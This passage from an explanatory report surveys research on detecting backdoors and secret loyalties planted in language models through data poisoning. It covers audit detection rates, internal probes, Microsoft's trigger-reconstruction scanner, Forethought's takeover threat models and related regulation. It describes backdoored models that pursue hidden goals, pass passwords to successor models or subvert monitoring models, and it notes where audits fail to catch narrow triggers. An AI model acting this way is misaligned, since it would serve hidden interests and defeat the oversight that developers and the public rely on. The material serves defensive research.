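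Those are shares of responses, so an auditor who knew the name would have had some evidence against all three models. But when Lamerton and Roger mixed the poison with more ordinary conversations, only two of 450 responses revealed the loyalty, even when the auditor knew the name. An auditor could test every plausible politician, but would need to test each under every plausible condition. Testing 100 politicians under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations. The auditor would also need to compare politicians with one another, because ordinary models sometimes give answers that look loyal when an extreme user pushes them.

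Draganov and colleagues had more success detecting an attack that has no trigger. When they asked a model poisoned to favour Reagan about its favourite things, a second model flagged a problem in every test, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model. The same questions worked much less well on a model poisoned to favour Catholicism only when a prompt mentions Reagan. Petri, an automated tool that holds long conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores in both cases.

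### Looking inside the model

An auditor with access to a model's parameters can measure its internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. They fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to the models' activity on examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The probe then separated inputs with the trigger from those without it, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%.

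A probe can raise an alarm when someone uses the trigger, but it doesn't find the trigger in advance. False alarms could be a problem. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a probe that wrongly flags one ordinary input in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Lamerton and Roger also note that nobody knows whether probes would work on models trained to resist them.

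Recognising a trigger is also different from disabling the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch to French or German after a trigger. The researchers already knew the trigger and found patterns of internal activity that identified it almost perfectly. Suppressing some of these patterns stopped the switch, but suppressing others had no effect on it.

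Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger without knowing it or what the backdoor does. It relies on three properties that the researchers found in backdoored models:

- The model pays attention to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied.
- The model tends to memorise its poisoned training examples. When given only the special markers that structure a chat, it may reproduce parts of them, including the trigger.
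- Fragments and variations of the trigger often activate the backdoor too.

The scanner first gets the model to produce memorised text, then scores short passages from that text on the three properties and ranks them as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 20%. For six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all cases. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

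The third property has some independent support. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also made backdoored models produce harmful responses. But in Souly and colleagues' experiments, phrases similar to the trigger soon stopped activating the backdoor when pretraining continued on clean data. A backdoor planted early in pretraining may therefore be harder for the scanner to detect than one that researchers added just before the test.

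The second property seems weaker when the trigger is a topic or a tone instead of a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The paper's method, which scores texts by comparing two models, made that text stand out. The text wouldn't have activated the backdoor, but an auditor could have used it to decide where to look.

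| Method | What the auditors knew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, Lamerton and Roger | That the model might have a secret loyalty | 0% of responses revealed it |
| Fixed prompts, Lamerton and Roger | Which kind of user activates it | 0% |
| Fixed prompts, Lamerton and Roger | Which politician it favours | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique |
| Microsoft's scanner | Neither the trigger nor the behaviour | 36 of 41 models with fixed outputs found |
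| Probe, MacDiarmid and colleagues | The general kind of backdoor, but not the trigger | Score above 99% |

The scanner and the probe were tested on backdoors with a specific trigger, so their results don't show that looking inside a model would reveal a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger suggest trying this on their models, but they tested them only from the outside.

### Combining the two kinds of audit

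Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditing the data and the model together, because access to the training data makes it easier to audit the model. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that this access helps a lot. Their auditors made no progress until they knew the politician's name, which they could have learned from a single poisoned conversation in the training set.

An audit can also guide the search for poisoned data. An auditor who finds that a model writes insecure code for one company can search the training data for that company's name, which is much easier than searching for poison of any kind. Banerjee and Aarne call for better tools for this, including methods that trace a model's behaviour to the training examples that caused it.

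Both audits may miss an attack like the Reagan backdoor, which the filters and most of the questions failed to detect. Banerjee and Aarne therefore also recommend limiting what a deployed model can do and monitoring its actions, in case it is compromised.

### Forethought's research agenda

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) asks which of these defences would matter most if poisoning could help someone seize power. Forethought, a research organisation, expects that to become possible once AI systems match human experts at AI research. It considers three attacks:

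- A secret loyalty without a password, in which the model pursues a hidden goal all the time and gives its successors the same goal.
- A secret loyalty with a password, which an insider could place in a system prompt or a codebase. Copies of the model that see the password could pass it on to others.
- A password that removes a model's safety restrictions. An insider could then use the model to poison future ones, or to take over the models that monitor for such attacks.

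Forethought rates the last as much less dangerous than the other two, but possibly much harder to prevent. It then sets out three plans, depending on how good a company's security is. The last column gives the share of additional research effort Forethought would devote to each plan.

| Plan | Audits the trained model | Prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another | Keeps tamper-proof records of all training data | Research effort |
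|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 40% |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | About 55% |
| C | Yes | No | No | About 5% |

Forethought suspects leading companies are currently in the Plan C situation, where an attacker doesn't need to poison anything because replacing the model is easier. Forethought thinks companies will probably have reached Plan A by the time the danger is real, since capable AI could help them build the record-keeping. Plan B gets the most effort because companies would probably be in that situation if superhuman AI arrived within a few years.

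The research would pit an attacking team against a defending team. The defenders commit to their methods, the attackers get more and more access until they succeed, and the defenders then look for the countermeasure that takes the fewest resources. One idea for defenders is to plant ten passwords of their own, train the model to ignore them, and check whether it also stops responding to a password they don't know.

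Forethought argues for starting now mainly because good defences take time to develop. The work could also show when the danger is getting close and which security measures companies need to begin building early.

Existing experiments fall far short of the attacks Forethought fears. Making a model name Reagan as its favourite president, or adopt a Hitler persona, doesn't show that poisoned data can make it plan strategically for someone's benefit. Lamerton and Roger needed about 60,000 training conversations to instil even a narrow loyalty, but fewer than 900 examples to create a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger in the same setup. Forethought accepts that current models couldn't carry out a catastrophic attack. In January 2026 it also thought that testing a model from the outside would probably catch a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's results from May are evidence against that for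 loyalties that appear only under narrow conditions, though auditors would have more to notice if a model pursued its goal all the time.

### Official guidance and law

Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary security standards for AI developers, with three levels based on the attacker's resources. The lowest level would protect against about ten experienced people with up to $1 million, and the highest against a government that can assign 1,000 people and close to $1 billion over several years. They also want the US government to pay specialists to attack AI companies' systems. The specialists would poison copies of a training system, because damaging a real run could cost millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how to test pretraining attacks this way, since the poison would have to survive the whole development process.

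In May 2025, US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published guidance on AI data security. It advises organisations to track where their data comes from, verify it with hashes and sign it digitally.

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers of those systems will have to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data, which the Act calls "data poisoning". The Act doesn't prescribe a particular filter or audit, so providers will have to justify their choices with evidence like the detection rates above.
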